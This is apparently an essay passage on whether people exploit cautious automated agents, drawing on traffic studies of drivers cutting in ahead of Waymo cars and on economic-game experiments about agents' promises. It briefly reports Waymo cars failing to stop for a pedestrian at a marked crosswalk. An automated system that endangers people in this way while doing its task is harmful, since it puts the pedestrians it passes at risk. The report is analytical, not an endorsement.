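| | Ahead of the Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
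| Gaps under 10 m | 68% | 52% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9% | 14% |
| Median speed relative to the car behind | 6.9 km/h faster | 3.8 km/h faster |

Drivers left about 2 metres less room ahead of the Waymo, and the difference remained when the researchers compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at similar speeds. But the smallest gaps were less common ahead of the Waymo.

The researchers see the speed difference in the last row as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to give way. The paper's definitions of relative speed conflict in places, but on the most consistent reading, the car pulling in was usually faster than the Waymo and so moving away from it. That takes less room, so part of the shorter gap may be unrelated to the type of car behind. Alhuraish and colleagues also suggest that drivers may correctly expect a Waymo to brake reliably, or that the larger distance it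 keeps from the car ahead may create more openings. The data show that people drive differently near a Waymo, but not that they mean to exploit it.

Earlier research on how closely people follow automated cars is also disputed, according to *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024). What people have heard about the cars may explain some of the disagreement. *In the driver's mind* (2024) notes that drivers accepted shorter gaps ahead of automated cars in two experiments where researchers had told them how the cars behave. Three studies that gave no such information found no significant difference, and neither did the paper's own experiment on overtaking with a car oncoming. One of the two experiments that informed drivers, the Dutch field test *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, had only 18 participants, and the car they met only appeared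 to drive itself.

A description of a car's behaviour is the closest thing in these studies to an agent's announcement. If people take shorter gaps because they have heard that a car always yields, the description has made them less considerate. GPT-5.2's announcements had the opposite effect in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, but its promises were conditional. An agent that promises to be fair whatever happens may, like the cautious car, make people less considerate.

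Exploitation is also only one of several reactions. Ten of the 52 people whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed mentioned taking advantage of automated cars, for instance by cutting them off or stepping out in front of them. One said it had become "really fun to play with them". But 19 said they were more cautious around the cars, and 17 said they waited for them to pass. These counts show how many people raised each subject in an interview, not how common each behaviour is on the street.

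Some aggressive driving around automated vehicles may be impatience. Minnesota's transport department, MnDOT, commissioned a study because of reports that drivers in Rochester were following a slow automated shuttle too closely and overtaking it at crosswalks. A slow human driver might have provoked the same behaviour.

### When the cars became more assertive

Jurgis Karpus, who led the experiments on exploiting AI, asked in LMU's account of them whether self-driving cars should become less polite if people refuse to let them into traffic. Waymo has since moved in that direction. Chris Ludwick, a product manager there, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco. For example, the cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped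 delivery truck, as a human driver would.

Like the fair agents of Wang and colleagues, these cars usually give way but also look after their own interests. It is unclear whether other road users treat them any better as a result. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver describes cutting the cars off, while other people say the cars have become more aggressive. Such anecdotes cannot show whether exploitation has fallen. Alhuraish and colleagues used a dataset first described in 2021, so their recordings predate the change that Bindley reports. Applying the same method to newer recordings would show whether drivers now leave the cars more room, although other changes since then could also explain any difference.

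Waymo's cars sometimes failed to yield even before people started calling them aggressive. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post*, who documented more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk within a week.

Even if assertive cars deter exploitation, this may not apply to an agent that shares money. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player defects no matter how often the partner breaks its word, whereas a pedestrian who steps in front of a car that doesn't stop may die. Suppose a selfish pedestrian values saving a few seconds at 5 cents and avoiding being hit at a million dollars. The pedestrian should then wait if the chance of being hit is more than one in 20 million. These values are illustrative, but they show how a tiny chance that a car won't stop could deter exploitation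 without making anyone think the car is fair.

### How well games predict conduct elsewhere

Games are an uncertain guide to behaviour outside the laboratory, even when everyone involved is human. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, compared people's choices in several games with their behaviour in field situations and their reports of past behaviour, and found that the games explained little of either.

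In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) measured conditional cooperation among groups of people in Ethiopia who manage forests together. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, partly because conditional cooperators put more effort into monitoring. This is a correlation, and living in a well-run group may teach people to cooperate conditionally.

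The two results are compatible. One person's odd choices affect a group's average less than they affect a prediction about an individual, and managing a forest closely resembles a public goods game among lasting partners. A customer dealing with a company's agent isn't part of such a group and often has no shared resource to manage. The weak link that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found for individuals is therefore probably the better guide to one customer's behavior. It makes any prediction less certain but gives no reason to raise or lower it.

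Stakes and duration also differ. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a student who cheated a cooperative partner gained 0.6 yuan, while the chatbot's error cost Moffatt more than 650 Canadian dollars. Higher stakes increase both the temptation to exploit an agent and the loss from trusting one that breaks its promise, so their overall effect could be in either direction.

The longer people use an agent, the more likely they are to see it break promises in a row. If the agent breaks one promise in ten at random, few people would see two broken promises in a row over ten jobs, but about 60% would over 100 jobs. In the human experiments, many players gave up on a partner after two or three defections. People might be more patient after dozens of kept promises, but ten-round experiments cannot show whether they are.
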